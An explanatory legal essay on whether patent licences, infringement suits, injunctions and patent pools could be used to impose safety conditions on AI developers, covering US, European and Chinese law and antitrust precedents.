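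Congress has narrowed this defence. Under the statute, as reproduced by the law firm Klarquist, requiring a licensee to buy a separate product or license another patent counts as misuse only if the patent owner has market power. The Federal Circuit also held in 2010 that the defence normally requires some harm to competition. Offering several patents together may even be necessary, because if two patents block each other, a licensee can't use either without both (Hovenkamp 2011).

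A requirement to test models that use the patented method would probably be safe. Requiring a developer to test all its models, including those that don't use the method, would be riskier. In 1969 the Supreme Court found misuse when a patent owner insisted on royalties for products that did not use its patents, and a defendant would argue that the broader testing requirement is misuse too. An owner that made developers buy the tests from its own subsidiary might also be tying a separate service to the patent.

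In the US, patent owners also cannot charge royalties for using an invention after the last licensed patent has expired. In *Brulotte v. Thys* (1964), farmers had agreed to pay for patented hop-picking machines each season and not to move them out of the county. Both terms continued after the patents expired, which the US Supreme Court treated as a sign that the owner was trying to extend its monopoly. The Court confirmed the ban on such royalties in 2015, in a dispute over a Spider-Man toy. Neither case concerned safety, but a testing duty that outlasted the patents would no longer be enforceable under patent law and might not be enforceable as a contract either. European law is more lenient about payments. In a 2016 case involving Genentech, the EU's highest court allowed an owner to collect royalties even though the patent had been revoked, as long as the licensee was free to end the agreement.

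### A service over the internet

Suppose Alder owns a patent on a method that a model uses each time it answers, and licenses it to Fir, an AI developer that runs its model on its own servers. If the licence is conditional on a current safety test and the test lapses, every later answer infringes the patent. A patent condition therefore works better when the developer runs the model on its own servers than in any other arrangement.

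Fir's users receive only text. Alder's condition affects them through Fir, which can refuse requests or close accounts. For example, the licence might allow Fir to serve only customers whose identity it has checked. If Fir knowingly served anonymous customers, it would infringe. If a customer used a false passport that Fir had no reason to doubt, Alder would probably have no useful claim against either Fir or the customer.

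It is less clear whether users need permission. In *Centillion v. Qwest* (2011), the Federal Circuit held that a telephone company's customers "used" a patented billing system when they requested reports from it, although the company owned most of the equipment. If Alder's patent covered a system as well as a method, people who sent prompts to an unlicensed service might also infringe. Users of a licensed service are probably safe, but the legal reason is uncertain because exhaustion requires a sale and Fir sells them no item. The same problem arises under SAIL's licence, which gives a member's customers no direct rights. Legal 500 advises lawyers to study the transaction and the patent claims before relying on exhaustion for a hosted model.

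### Weights for a particular business

Now suppose Fir gives a bank, Elm, a copy of the model's weights to run on the bank's own computers. Alder can still require Fir to test the model before delivering it. Whether Alder can set conditions on how Elm uses the model depends mainly on two unsettled questions.

One question is whether the file embodies the patented method as Intel's chips did. Elm would argue that the weights have no reasonable use except in the network they were trained for, and that an ordinary computer supplies the rest. Alder would answer that its invention is a way of doing calculations, which is in the software, not the weights. Elm's argument is stronger if Fir also supplied the software.

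The other is whether Fir sold the file or only licensed it. Software companies usually say they license their products, and an appeals court accepted this in a 2010 copyright case, *Vernor v. Autodesk*, where the contract seriously restricted use and transfer. The Supreme Court's reasoning about exhaustion concerns the transfer of ownership, so a one-year licence that required Elm to delete the file afterwards would look much less like a sale than the supply of a permanent copy for a single payment. The EU's highest court held in 2012 that supplying a permanent copy of software for a fee is a sale under copyright law, whatever the contract calls it. Courts might not take the same approach to patents.

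If Fir did sell an item that embodies the method, Alder can't enforce conditions on Elm's use of that item. Alder could still have rights under other patents, because selling a product exhausts only the patents that the product substantially embodies. For example, a patent on an inventive way of fine-tuning models would probably survive the sale of a model that Elm might want to fine-tune, and Alder could attach a safety condition to a licence for that patent.

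Alder may also be able to control who supplies weights, even if it has no patent on them. In *Dawson Chemical v. Rohm and Haas* (1980), the patent covered a way of using the chemical propanil to kill weeds in rice fields, but not propanil itself. According to the decision's text on Justia, suing competitors that supplied propanil for this use was not patent misuse, because the law gives patent owners limited control over goods with no other substantial use. Weights that work only in a patented network seem similar. However, the rule covers only sellers who know about the patent, and courts could disagree about whether it covers files.

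### Weights that anyone can download

If Alder's licence lets Fir publish the weights with conditions attached, Alder will struggle to enforce those conditions. Publishing the weights for free would not avoid exhaustion. In *LifeScan v. Shasta* (2013), a company had given away many of its blood-sugar meters to encourage people to buy test strips, and the Federal Circuit held that giving away an item exhausts the patent just as selling it does.

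But downloading a file makes a new copy, and exhaustion covers only the original item. In *Bowman v. Monsanto* (2013), a farmer bought patented soybeans that a licensed grower had sold, planted them and saved part of the harvest to plant again. The Supreme Court held that he could use or resell the beans he had bought, but could not grow new ones without permission. Alder could argue that each downloader likewise needs a licence for the new copy and must accept its conditions. The Court limited its decision to the case before it and suggested that copying might be treated differently when it is a necessary but incidental step in using a product, so it is unclear how courts would treat model weights.

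Alder would do better to let Fir host the model but not publish the weights. This is a limit on the licensee, like the home-use limit on amplifiers, so Fir would infringe if it published them. People who then downloaded and ran the model would normally infringe too, because patent infringement doesn't require knowledge of the patent. This seems true even if they didn't know Fir had breached its licence. The Supreme Court stressed the buyer's knowledge of the breach when it explained the amplifier case in 2017, but it also said that a sale the owner never authorised cannot exhaust its rights. Still, Alder could hardly sue thousands of people in dozens of countries, many of which may not have granted it a patent.

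### Drafting a safety condition

Alder's first attempt at a safety condition might read:

> Fir may use the method in a deployed model only if the model has passed an outside safety evaluation. A serious incident suspends this permission until Fir has corrected the cause.

Almost every important word is open to dispute. Fir could say that a trial with 5,000 customers is not deployment, or that a model it fine-tuned last week is still the one that passed in January. SAIL's members face similar uncertainty over which models their licence covers, but a mistake there usually costs money, while an unclear clause here could leave an unsafe model running. US courts tend to read ambiguous terms as promises rather than conditions, partly to avoid taking away a party's rights over a technicality. If a court read the clause as a promise, Alder would lose its infringement claim and would have to prove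 a loss under the contract.

Replacing "safety" with a measurable limit helps, but the limit also needs rules about retesting. Suppose a model passes if it gives harmful answers to fewer than 10 of 1,000 test requests. A model that gives harmful answers 1.2 percent of the time would still pass about 24 percent of the time by luck. If Fir could test that model three times with fresh requests and keep the best result, the chance of passing would be more than half. Alder should therefore allow a retest only after Fir has changed the model.

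Alder should also have an outside evaluator judge the results. If Alder judged them itself, a competitor would control Fir's product, and Fir could claim that any refusal was in bad faith. Building contracts have long made payment depend on an architect's certificate, and courts usually accept the architect's decision unless there was fraud, bad faith or an obvious mistake. The contract should name several evaluators, because a sole evaluator could close or raise its prices.

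The cure period, the time a licensee has to fix a breach before losing its permission, involves a similar compromise. SAIL gives members thirty days to drop a lawsuit before a suspension begins. Thirty days is reasonable for a late certificate but too long for a model that has just helped someone cause serious harm. But suspending the licence immediately might cut off a hospital that relies on the model. Alder could reduce this problem by letting Fir return to an earlier version that had passed.

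A second draft might read:

> 1. Fir may use the method to answer outside users only with a model version that holds a valid certificate. Any further training creates a new version.
> 2. A certificate is a written statement by an evaluator on List A that the version met every limit on List B. It lasts one year, and Fir has 30 days after that to renew it.
> 3. A certificate becomes invalid 72 hours after an evaluator on List A tells Fir in writing that the version contributed to an event on List C. It becomes valid again when the evaluator confirms that Fir has corrected the cause.
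> 4. Fir may not give anyone else a copy of the weights.
> 5. These terms end when the last licensed patent expires.

List C might include a death, financial losses above a stated sum, or an incident that Fir had to report to a government. The evaluator would still have to judge whether the model contributed to the event, which may take months if the user also had other sources of help. Alder could ask for a suspension while the evaluator investigates, but developers would be less willing to accept that.

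The fourth clause matters because a suspension affects only future acts. If the licence had let Fir sell copies and Fir had sold forty in March, a suspension in June would stop Fir from running its own service and selling more copies, but it would probably not stop the forty buyers from using theirs.

Fir could still fight the condition in court. It could argue that the evaluator had acted in bad faith, or that Alder had given up its right to object by ignoring earlier breaches. It could also ask a judge to keep the licence in force during the dispute, which might extend a 72-hour deadline to a year.

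Fir's strongest challenge would be to the patent itself. Since *Lear v. Adkins* (1969), a licensee has generally been free to argue that the licensed patent is invalid, and since *MedImmune v. Genentech* (2007) it has been able to do so without first breaking the licence. Alder might add a term that ends the licence if Fir attacks the patent, as SAIL's does, but courts have not clearly settled how far such terms can go. If Fir won, the patent would be unenforceable against everyone, so the condition would no longer bind Alder's other licensees either. Each additional developer that Alder bound to strict terms would also have a reason to bring that case.

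## Could a patent holder prove infringement and stop an AI system?

A safety condition binds only developers that take the licence. Suppose Fir turns down Alder's licence and launches a chatbot that Alder suspects of using its patented method. To stop the chatbot, Alder has to find evidence, get past the early stages of a lawsuit, win, and then persuade a judge to issue an injunction. Fir can normally keep running the chatbot in the meantime.

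### What outsiders can detect

If the patent covers a training method, Alder may never find out whether Fir uses it. Fir trains its models in its own data centre, and different training methods can produce models that give very similar answers. If Fir publishes the weights, anyone can see how the layers fit together, but they can seldom work out from the weights how Fir trained the model. Alder would have to rely on research papers, former employees or careless remarks.

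Outsiders can learn more about how a model runs. Developers used to show customers the probabilities of several candidate tokens and let them adjust those probabilities. In 2024 researchers used these features to work out a network's width (how many numbers it uses to represent each token), and most providers then restricted them. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the probability of the token the model chose and the time it took to respond. On 32 open models, its estimates of width were wrong by 23 percent on average. For models with at least three billion weights, its estimates of depth and total size were wrong by about 53 percent, even when the width was right.

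The method needs more than 200 billion tokens for a large model, which would cost more than $2 million at $10 per million tokens. Alder would also learn little from it that matters in court, because few patent claims depend on a network's size. The method assumes that the model is a stack of transformer layers, so it can't prove that Fir uses attention.

Some ways of generating text faster are easier to spot. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together instead of writing them one by one. When the large model rejects a draft, the text arrives more slowly. *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* (2024) describes how response times can reveal this, and Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024), in *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, found similar patterns in the size of the data packets that a server sends. Both papers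 are about privacy, but a patent owner could use the same patterns as evidence. A provider could hide these patterns by padding its packets or sending tokens in batches.

Price lists can also help a patent holder prove infringement. A discount on repeated prompts implies that the developer stores earlier calculations, although Fir might argue that this cache takes its system outside the claim.

### From complaint to source code

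A US patent owner's lawyers must investigate before they file suit, and the complaint must contain enough facts to make infringement plausible. In *Bot M8 v. Sony* (2021), the Federal Circuit held that an owner need not prove every element of a claim at this stage, but can't just repeat the claim's wording and assert that the product matches it.

Evidence of infringement is much easier to gather for ordinary products. In *Woodstream Corporation v. Bird Buddy, Inc*, the plaintiffs had a patent on a bird feeder with a camera. Bird Buddy argued that the complaint didn't show its feeder had the features the patent required, but the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware refused to dismiss the case. Anyone can buy a bird feeder and take it apart, but Alder can buy only answers from Fir's chatbot. It would have to build its complaint from timing tests, published papers and Fir's marketing.

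If the complaint survives, Alder gets far better evidence through discovery, the disclosure that US courts order before trial. Fir would normally have to hand over design documents and training records, let Alder's experts read its source code on a secure computer, and make its engineers answer questions under oath. Judges usually restrict the most sensitive material to outside lawyers and experts, so an activist who learned through a lawsuit that a model was dangerous might be unable to tell the public.

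European courts order less disclosure. A German court can order an inspection if infringement is sufficiently likely. The Unified Patent Court, which hears patent cases for 18 EU countries, can send someone to secure evidence at a company's premises, sometimes without warning. In both systems, the patent owner must already have some evidence of infringement before the court will order these measures.

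### The lawsuits of 2025 and 2026

Some patent owners have filed infringement complaints against leading AI developers. In July 2026 the University of Tennessee Research Foundation, which Brittain describes as a nonprofit that licenses the university's inventions, sued Anthropic in Delaware. CNA's *University of Tennessee sues Anthropic over neural network technology* reports that this is thought to be the first patent suit against the company, and that the foundation wants damages and an order to stop the alleged infringement.

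The foundation's two patents concern machine learning inspired by neuroscience. According to The Sociable's *University of Tennessee Patent Lawsuit Opens New Legal Front*, the complaint refers to Anthropic's coding products, and Anthropic denies infringing. The research group behind the patents works on spiking neural networks, in which artificial neurons exchange brief pulses. Language models don't normally work this way, so the outcome of the case may depend on how broadly the court reads the claims.

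On 12 November 2026 Flinn Artificial Intelligence Technologies sued Anthropic and OpenAI in the same court over five patents. Two inventors had applied for them in 2015 and 2016, before Google applied to patent the transformer. The patents cover attention for training, according to Weld's *Anthropic Accused Of Infringing AI Attention Patents* (2026). Flinn is seeking money, and the abilities at issue include reasoning, memory, coding and working as an agent, according to Antena 3's *Anthropic și OpenAI sunt date în judecată* (2026).

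A company called MITII sued OpenAI in California in January 2026, and the court dismissed the suit 119 days later, barring MITII from bringing it again. Patsnap, which sells patent-search software, found no public explanation for the dismissal. The parties may have settled, or MITII may have given up.

Chipmakers are easier targets because a plaintiff can buy a chip and cut it open. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Hit With Patent Suit Over GPU Products Used in AI Servers* (2026) reports that MonolithIC 3D accused Nvidia in March 2026 of infringing six patents with chips used in AI servers. In 2024 Neural AI sued Nvidia over three patents it had acquired from Neurala that July, according to Mondaq's *NVIDIA AI Chips Targeted in New West Texas Complaint*.

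No US court appears to have ordered a developer to withdraw a language model for infringing a patent.

### Moving the infringement abroad

A firm might avoid a US patent by moving some of its work to another country, but how well this works depends on whether the patent claims a system or a method. BlackBerry phones, made by the Canadian company Research In Motion (RIM), sent emails through a relay in Canada. NTP, which owned patents on wireless email, sued RIM in the United States. In *NTP v. Research In Motion* (2005), the Federal Circuit held that American customers used the patented system in the United States, because they controlled it and benefited from it there. But a company uses a patented method in the United States only if every step takes place there, so RIM did not infringe the method claims. RIM settled the case in 2006 for $612.5 million.

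If Fir served American customers from a data centre in Toronto, Alder could not enforce a method claim against the service. Alder might still enforce a system claim, by arguing that the customers use the system in the United States and that Fir encourages them to. An owner who wants to restrain AI should therefore claim the invention as both a method and a system.

Training is even easier to move abroad, because no customer is waiting for a response. The right to block imports made with a patented process may not help Alder, because trained weights may not count as a product. In *Bayer v. Housey* (2003), Housey had patented a way of testing whether a substance affects a protein, and accused Bayer of running such tests abroad and using the results in the United States. The Federal Circuit held that this right covers physical goods, not information. Weights are numbers that Fir can send over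 the internet, so they look more like Bayer's results than like physical goods. In 2007, however, a California court treated an electronic catalogue compiled abroad as a product, which leaves some room for argument.

German law may be more favourable to owners of patents on training methods. In 2012 Germany's highest civil court accepted that encoded video data could be the direct product of a patented process, but in 2016 it refused to treat the findings of a medical test that way. Model weights have some features in common with both the video data and the test findings.

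The US International Trade Commission can order customs officers to stop infringing imports, and it doesn't have to apply the test that courts use for injunctions. But its power covers only physical goods. ClearCorrect, which makes plastic aligners for straightening teeth, had digital models of the aligners designed in Pakistan and sent to Texas, where it printed them. In *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015), the Federal Circuit held that the commission has no authority over digital transmissions. The commission could therefore keep out infringing AI chips, but not an AI model sent over the internet.

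The government has encouraged patent owners to use the commission. IPWatchdog's *DOJ and USPTO File Statement Backing Injunctions for NPEs* (2026) reports that the Justice Department and the patent office told the commission that import bans should be the normal remedy for infringement. They did so in a case brought by Netlist, a memory-chip company, against Samsung, according to MLex's *Netlist complaint against Samsung at USITC draws interest from USPTO, DOJ*. The companies later settled their disputes, and *Fed. Circ. Upholds PTAB's Ax Of Netlist Patent Claims* (Lidgett, 2026) reports that claims in three Netlist patents remain invalid.

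A safety nonprofit would find it hard to use the US International Trade Commission, because the patent owner has to show that a US industry exists around its patent, for example through manufacturing or substantial investment in licensing. A nonprofit that makes no products and doesn't license its patent to anyone could not show this.

### Lawsuits are slower than model releases

US patent cases typically take two or three years to reach trial, and an appeal often adds more than a year. Surveys of American patent lawyers put the median cost of a large case at roughly $4 million for each side. Owners also risk losing the patents they enforce. When US courts rule on a patent's validity, they find it invalid somewhat more than 40 percent of the time. The patent office has cancelled every challenged claim in well over half of the reviews it completed in recent years. These invalidation rates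 overstate the weakness of the average patent, since defendants choose which patents to challenge.

Collision Communications' case against Samsung shows how long the process can take. Collision sued in 2023 over wireless technology in smartphones and won a verdict in autumn 2025, but in May 2026 the judge refused to stop Samsung's sales. Collision had asked for an injunction on only one of its four patents because the other three had so little time left.

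Leading AI developers release new models every few months. If Fir released one every four months and the case took three years, Fir would have released nine by the judgment. Alder would not have to sue over each of them, because an injunction also covers later products that don't differ significantly from the one the court considered. But Fir would have had three years to find another method.

### Would a US judge order Fir to stop?

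Before 2006, a US patent owner who won its case nearly always got an injunction. Acri (2024), in *Injunctive Relief in Patent Cases*, cites estimates of 94 to 100 percent. That changed with *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), in which the owner of a patent on an online marketplace had failed to agree a licence with eBay. The Supreme Court held that an owner must show four things:

1. It has suffered harm that money cannot repair.
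2. Damages and similar remedies are inadequate.
3. The hardship to the owner without an injunction outweighs the hardship to the infringer with one.
4. An injunction would not harm the public interest.

The Court rejected both automatic injunctions and automatic refusals. Courts have since treated competitors very differently from other owners. *Permanent Injunctions in Patent Litigation After eBay* (2016), by the law professor Christopher Seaman, covers contested decisions over seven and a half years. According to his summary on the blog Written Description (2015), patent holders won an injunction in 72.5 percent of these decisions. The rate was 16 percent for patent assertion entities and 80 percent for all other owners. Judges who found irreparable harm usually pointed to competitive losses, such as lost market share, which a firm that sells nothing cannot suffer.

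These percentages leave out owners who no longer ask for an injunction. Acri, who had funding from the Hudson Institute's programme on intellectual property, studied cases from 2000 to 2023. She estimates that *eBay* reduced permanent injunctions by 91.2 percent for owners that make no products and by 66.7 percent for operating companies. Requests for them fell by almost as much.

If Alder sells a chatbot that competes with Fir's, it therefore has a reasonable chance of an injunction. A nonprofit's chances look poor, but they may be better than Seaman's 16 percent suggests. Patent assertion entities want royalties, so a judge can reasonably conclude that money would satisfy them. A nonprofit that refuses every licence on safety grounds could truthfully argue that no payment would repair the harm. In a partial precedent, a Texas court granted an injunction in 2007 to CSIRO, the Australian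 government's research agency, which sold no Wi-Fi products but used its licensing income to fund research. An appeals court reopened the question of the patent's validity the following year.

### The government backs owners that make nothing

The US government has tried to make injunctions easier to get. In June 2025 the Justice Department and the patent office filed a statement in *Radian v. Samsung*, where Radian, a licensing company, was seeking a preliminary injunction (an order that applies before trial). The agencies argued that patents are hard to value, so damages may not compensate even an owner that makes no products. Samsung (2025) replied that the government had taken no position on whether Radian should win. RPX's *Motion Drawing US Government's Interest in Expanding Access to Injunctive Relief* (2025) reports that Radian withdrew its request in July. The case later settled.

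The agencies tried again in Collision's case in February 2026, after a jury had awarded Collision $445 million and found that Samsung infringed wilfully. Judge Rodney Gilstrap decided in Collision's favour on both irreparable harm and the adequacy of damages, although the law firm Knobbe Martens had doubted that the government's statements would change how courts judge either. Comparative Patent Remedies' *Judge Gilstrap's Opinion in Collision v. Samsung* (2026) notes that he accepted the government's reasons for thinking royalties inadequate. Gilstrap hears almost a fifth of all US patent cases, according to RPX's *High Damage Awards in 2025*.

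The judge still refused the injunction, because Collision had not shown that the balance of hardships or the public interest favoured it. Collision said that Samsung could stop infringing within a month, but at trial it had told the jury that Samsung had no alternative to Collision's technology, which helped to justify higher damages. Rich (2026) sees a dilemma for patent owners that make no products, because evidence that a patent is valuable also makes an injunction look harsher.

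The dilemma would be worse for someone trying to restrain AI. The most useful patent is one that developers can't avoid, and enforcing it might shut down a service that millions of people use. Fir would bring witnesses from hospitals and schools. Alder could argue that an unsafe model also threatens the public, but a patent judge may not want to settle that dispute.

Alder could instead request an order that lapses as soon as Fir's model passes the safety test. Fir would then have to pay for the test and accept a delay, but it would not lose its business. A judge might be more willing to grant this narrower order, although no court seems to have considered such a request for AI.

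Lawyers disagree about what Collision's defeat means for other owners. Rich thinks owners like Collision will now find it nearly impossible to get an injunction without the government's support. *Why Collision v. Samsung Is Actually A Win For Patent Owners* (Akhlaghi, 2026) emphasises that the judge left open the possibility of an injunction, so companies can no longer assume that they will only have to pay. Collision has appealed, and *Big Tech Backs Samsung At Fed. Circ. Over Patent Injunctions* (Kass, 2026) reports that leading technology companies have urged the Federal Circuit to rule against it.

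In *The Justice Department Wants To Give Patent Trolls More Power*, Mullin (2026), of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argues that a patent on one feature shouldn't let its owner threaten a whole product line. A safety nonprofit would want the same power, though with better motives, and a rule that helped it would also help patent assertion entities.

### Germany, the Unified Patent Court and China

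German courts are much more willing to stop an infringer. A patent owner that proves infringement normally gets an injunction, even if it makes no products itself. Since 2021 courts have been able to refuse an injunction that would cause disproportionate hardship, but they have rarely done so. The main infringement courts often decide within about a year. A separate court rules on validity and usually takes longer, so a company may have to withdraw a product because of a patent that is later found invalid.

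The Unified Patent Court decides infringement and validity together and aims to finish in about a year. It normally grants injunctions to patent owners who win, and one order can cover all 18 countries. But the owner also risks losing the patent in all of them at once.

Alder has its best chance of an injunction in these courts if it holds a European patent, which is harder to get for a general-purpose network. Fir could respond by withdrawing from those countries and continuing elsewhere. If the European market were worth enough, Fir might instead accept Alder's safety terms and apply them worldwide, to avoid running two versions of its service.

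Chinese courts also usually order infringers to stop, often within about a year of the suit. But since 2016 they have had explicit authority to order payment instead when an injunction would harm the national or public interest. A judge might well use that authority in a case against a leading Chinese AI model.

### Governments can override the owner

Under 28 U.S.C. 1498, a patent holder cannot get an injunction against the US government or contractors working for it with its authorisation, and must instead claim compensation in a special court. When NTP's lawsuit threatened to shut down BlackBerry service, the Justice Department intervened to protect government users.

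If Fir ran its model for the US Army, Alder could not stop that work, though it could still sue over Fir's public chatbot. The government can also use the power as a threat. During the 2001 anthrax attacks, the health secretary suggested buying generic copies of Bayer's antibiotic Cipro, and Bayer lowered its price.

Many countries can also grant a compulsory licence, which lets someone else use a patent without the owner's consent in return for payment. The World Trade Organization's agreement on patents normally requires the applicant to have first tried to get a licence on reasonable terms, but a government can skip this step in an emergency. The licence must mainly serve the domestic market. For semiconductor technology, the agreement allows compulsory licences only for public non-commercial use or to correct anticompetitive behaviour, so chip patents are better protected from compulsory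 licensing than patents on models.

Governments have used these powers mostly for medicines. A German court granted a compulsory licence for an HIV drug in 2016, and a higher court upheld it in 2017. The United States has no general compulsory licensing scheme, but a judge who refuses an injunction and sets a royalty for future use creates something similar for one infringer.

A patent owner that refused licences on safety grounds would be especially vulnerable to having its patent overridden if the refusal worked. A government that shared the owner's concerns could regulate the method directly, and one that did not would have a reason to override the patent.

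### How much is the threat worth?

Fir doesn't need to know how a lawsuit would end. It only has to compare the cost of Alder's safety condition with the expected cost of infringing. Suppose Fir makes these guesses:

- The chance that Alder detects the infringement and sues is 0.3.
- If Alder sues, its chance of winning is 0.4.
- If Alder wins, Fir pays $200 million in damages.
- If Alder wins, the chance of an injunction is 0.2, and an injunction would cost Fir $5 billion.

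The chance that Alder sues and wins is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. A defeat would cost Fir an average of $200 million + 0.2 × $5 billion = $1.2 billion, so the expected cost of infringing is 0.12 × $1.2 billion = $144 million. Legal fees aside, Fir would accept a condition only if it cost less than this.

The injunction accounts for $120 million of the total, even though Fir has only a 2.4 percent chance of facing one. The table changes one assumption at a time.

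| Assumption | Expected cost of infringing |
|---|---|
| Original guesses | $144 million |
| Alder has no chance of an injunction | $24 million |
| Alder's chance of an injunction is 0.8, as a competitor's might be | $504 million |
| The method is visible from outside, so the chance of detection is 0.9 | $432 million |
| The court triples the damages because Fir infringed wilfully | $192 million |
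| Fir can switch to another method for $500 million | $36 million |

Akhlaghi argues that a 10 percent chance of a sales ban is worth far more than certain damages years later. This is true with Fir's numbers, since a tenth of $5 billion is $500 million. But if Fir could switch methods for less than $2 billion, the certain damages would be the larger threat.

An expected cost of $144 million is easily enough to make Fir accept a $2 million audit, but not a long pause. If Fir had revenue of $20 billion a year and a delayed release cost it a tenth of that revenue while it lasted, a delay of about 26 days would cost $144 million.

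Fir could also offer Alder money. Comparative Patent Remedies suggests that Collision probably wanted an injunction to gain bargaining power, not to remove Samsung from the market. A company like that would take the payment, but a nonprofit would have to refuse it.

The $200 million is probably too high for such an owner. A US court awards at least a reasonable royalty, which it often estimates from the owner's other licences. If Alder had licensed everyone else for free on condition that they tested their models, Fir would argue that a reasonable royalty was close to zero. Without the damages, Fir's expected cost would fall to $120 million, all from an injunction that Alder might not get.

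## Would competition law allow a patent pool meant to slow AI?

Fir would be worse off if Alder, Birch and Cedar all refused to license it. But if the three agreed with each other to refuse, Fir could sue, because an agreement between rivals can be illegal even when each could lawfully have made the same decision alone.

### Why agreeing is riskier than refusing

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, so a company acting alone can't break it. Courts judge most agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. They treat a few kinds, such as price fixing and agreements to limit output, as illegal per se, whatever the companies' reasons. The government can prosecute per se violations as crimes, and companies or customers who lose money can sue for three times the loss.

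Rivals may lawfully copy one another. If Alder announced in March that it would never license its patent, and Birch did the same in April, Fir would need more evidence to prove that they had agreed. It would help Fir to show that refusing made sense for Birch only if Alder refused too. AI companies have said much the same about slowing down. According to *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026), Anthropic wrote that it would expect to slow or pause development if other leading developers verifiably did so too.

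### The glass-container pool

In the early 1900s the Owens company developed the first fully automatic bottle-making machine, and licensed it so restrictively that many other glassmakers risked going out of business. They survived because of a rival machine, the gob feeder, which supplied lumps of molten glass for shaping. In *Hartford-Empire Co. v. United States* (1945), the U.S. Supreme Court described how a patent pool then took control of both machines.

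Hartford, which developed feeders and leased them to glassmakers, at first fought Owens over patents. In 1924 the two companies settled and began buying other people's feeder patents together. Hazel-Atlas, the second-largest container maker, used feeders of its own design and did not take a licence. Hartford sued it, and two appeals courts reached opposite conclusions. In 1932 Hazel-Atlas settled, paying Hartford $1 million and receiving a third of Hartford's licensing income above $850,000. Almost the whole industry then took licences.

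By 1938 the pool held more than 600 patents from Hartford and over 240 from four other companies. Machinery licensed by the pool produced 94 percent of the country's glass containers made with feeders and forming machines.

The pool used its licences to limit output. Some allowed a manufacturer to make only certain containers, and others capped the quantity. Hartford promised Thatcher that nobody else would get a licence for milk bottles as long as Thatcher made 108 million a year. Hazel-Atlas and Owens considered putting a limit on their fruit jar production in writing, decided against it, and mostly kept to the limit anyway. After consulting the largest manufacturers, Hartford also refused some applicants to avoid overstocking the market and to "stabilize" prices.

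The Supreme Court agreed that this was an illegal conspiracy. The trial judge had ordered the companies to license their existing patents for free, which the Supreme Court considered confiscation. But it still required them to license the main types of machine to anyone at standard royalties, without restrictions, and to drop their pending infringement suits.

This remedy would leave a pool that wanted to restrain AI worse off than if it had never formed, because its members would have to license the method to every developer, including those that had failed a safety test. The Court still let a single owner withhold an invention, as it had since the paper-bag case of 1908.

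### The carmakers' smog-control agreement

The glassmakers wanted higher prices, which would not be the aim of a safety pool. The carmakers' case is closer to the AI proposals because it concerned when companies would deploy a technology.

As smog worsened in Los Angeles, the American carmakers agreed in 1953 to research pollution controls together, according to Pop History Dig, a popular history site. In 1955 they also agreed to cross-license their patents on the equipment. Cross-licensing spreads inventions quickly, but it can also weaken the incentive to invent. A company has little reason to develop a device first if its competitors will automatically get it, and little to lose by waiting for one of them to develop it.

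In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, accusing them of conspiring to eliminate competition in developing and installing pollution-control equipment and in buying patents from outsiders. According to Time's *Cooperation or Conspiracy*, the government also claimed that the carmakers had delayed installation and acted only because outside firms had developed similar devices. Chrysler replied that the charges would "inevitably inhibit" joint work on pollution.

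No court decided who was right. In *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1969), the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California noted that a grand jury had investigated for eighteen months without indicting anyone. The parties then negotiated a consent decree, a settlement that a court enforces. New York, Los Angeles County and others wanted a trial or an admission of guilt, which would have helped them sue for triple damages. The carmakers refused to settle if they had to admit guilt, and the judge approved the decree without an admission.

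Twenty-two states and many others sued anyway. The plaintiffs conceded that they were not trying to prove any specific delay. An appeals court dismissed the suits in 1976 (Environmental Law Reporter, *In Re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*, 1976). The case is therefore good evidence of what the government will attack, but it does little to show that the cross-licence kept cleaner cars off the road.

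The court's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982), which updated the decree, barred the carmakers from agreeing to delay the equipment or to restrain one another's decisions about when to install it. It also required them to license the older patents from the 1955 arrangement to anyone for free, and to send the Justice Department most new cross-licences covering future patents. SAIL's members also license future patents to one another, but they have not agreed on when to release models.

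### What a lawful pool looks like

Under patent licensing guidelines they issued in 2017, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) apply the rule of reason to most pools and approve of combining patents that a manufacturer needs together. They are more concerned if a pool has market power and shuts out firms that can't compete without its patents, or if it discourages its members from doing research. They normally don't challenge a licence if the parties together have at most 20 percent of each affected market and the terms are not obviously anticompetitive. Together, the leading AI developers would probably exceed that share.

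Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. In the late 1990s the department cleared pools for the MPEG-2 video standard and for DVDs, including the DVD6C group's. The pools it cleared typically had these features:

1. They included only patents that were essential to the product or standard.
2. An independent expert checked which patents were essential.
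3. Each owner could still license its patents separately.
4. Every manufacturer could get a licence on similar terms.
5. Licensees could develop competing technology.

Bloomberg Government's *Burgeoning Patent Licensing Programs Necessitate Best Practices* (2025), by the lawyers Kappos and Liu, lists similar conditions and adds that licensees should be free to challenge the patents.

The first and third features would be awkward for a pool meant to restrain AI. If developers couldn't use Alder's method, they would turn to the closest substitute, so the pool would want patents on that too. But competition authorities want pools to leave out substitutes, because pooling them stops their owners from competing to license them. The pool would also want to stop its members from licensing developers it had rejected.

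The European Union's 2014 rules on technology licences expired on 30 April 2026. The European Commission's draft replacement, published in September 2025, kept the main tests. Licences between two competitors are exempt if their combined market share is at most 20 percent, unless they contain a serious restriction, such as a mutual limit on output. Pools fall outside this exemption, but the Commission's guidelines protect those that are open to all patent owners, contain only essential patents and license everyone on fair terms.

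The Commission has also punished rivals for holding back a technology. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so.

### Three possible designs

Suppose Alder, Birch and Cedar form a pool and agree never to license their three-step method to anyone. If they use it themselves, they are shutting out competitors. If they also agree not to use it, they have agreed to limit what they sell, which is close to what the government accused the carmakers of doing.

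Their best defence is that the method needs all three patents, so Alder's refusal would have blocked everyone anyway. This is a reasonable argument about the licences. But the three firms also compete to sell AI models, and without the agreement any of them could have changed its mind and tried to persuade the other two. A US court could easily treat the agreement as illegal per se. Fir could then sue for damages, and the owners couldn't enforce their patents while the violation continued.

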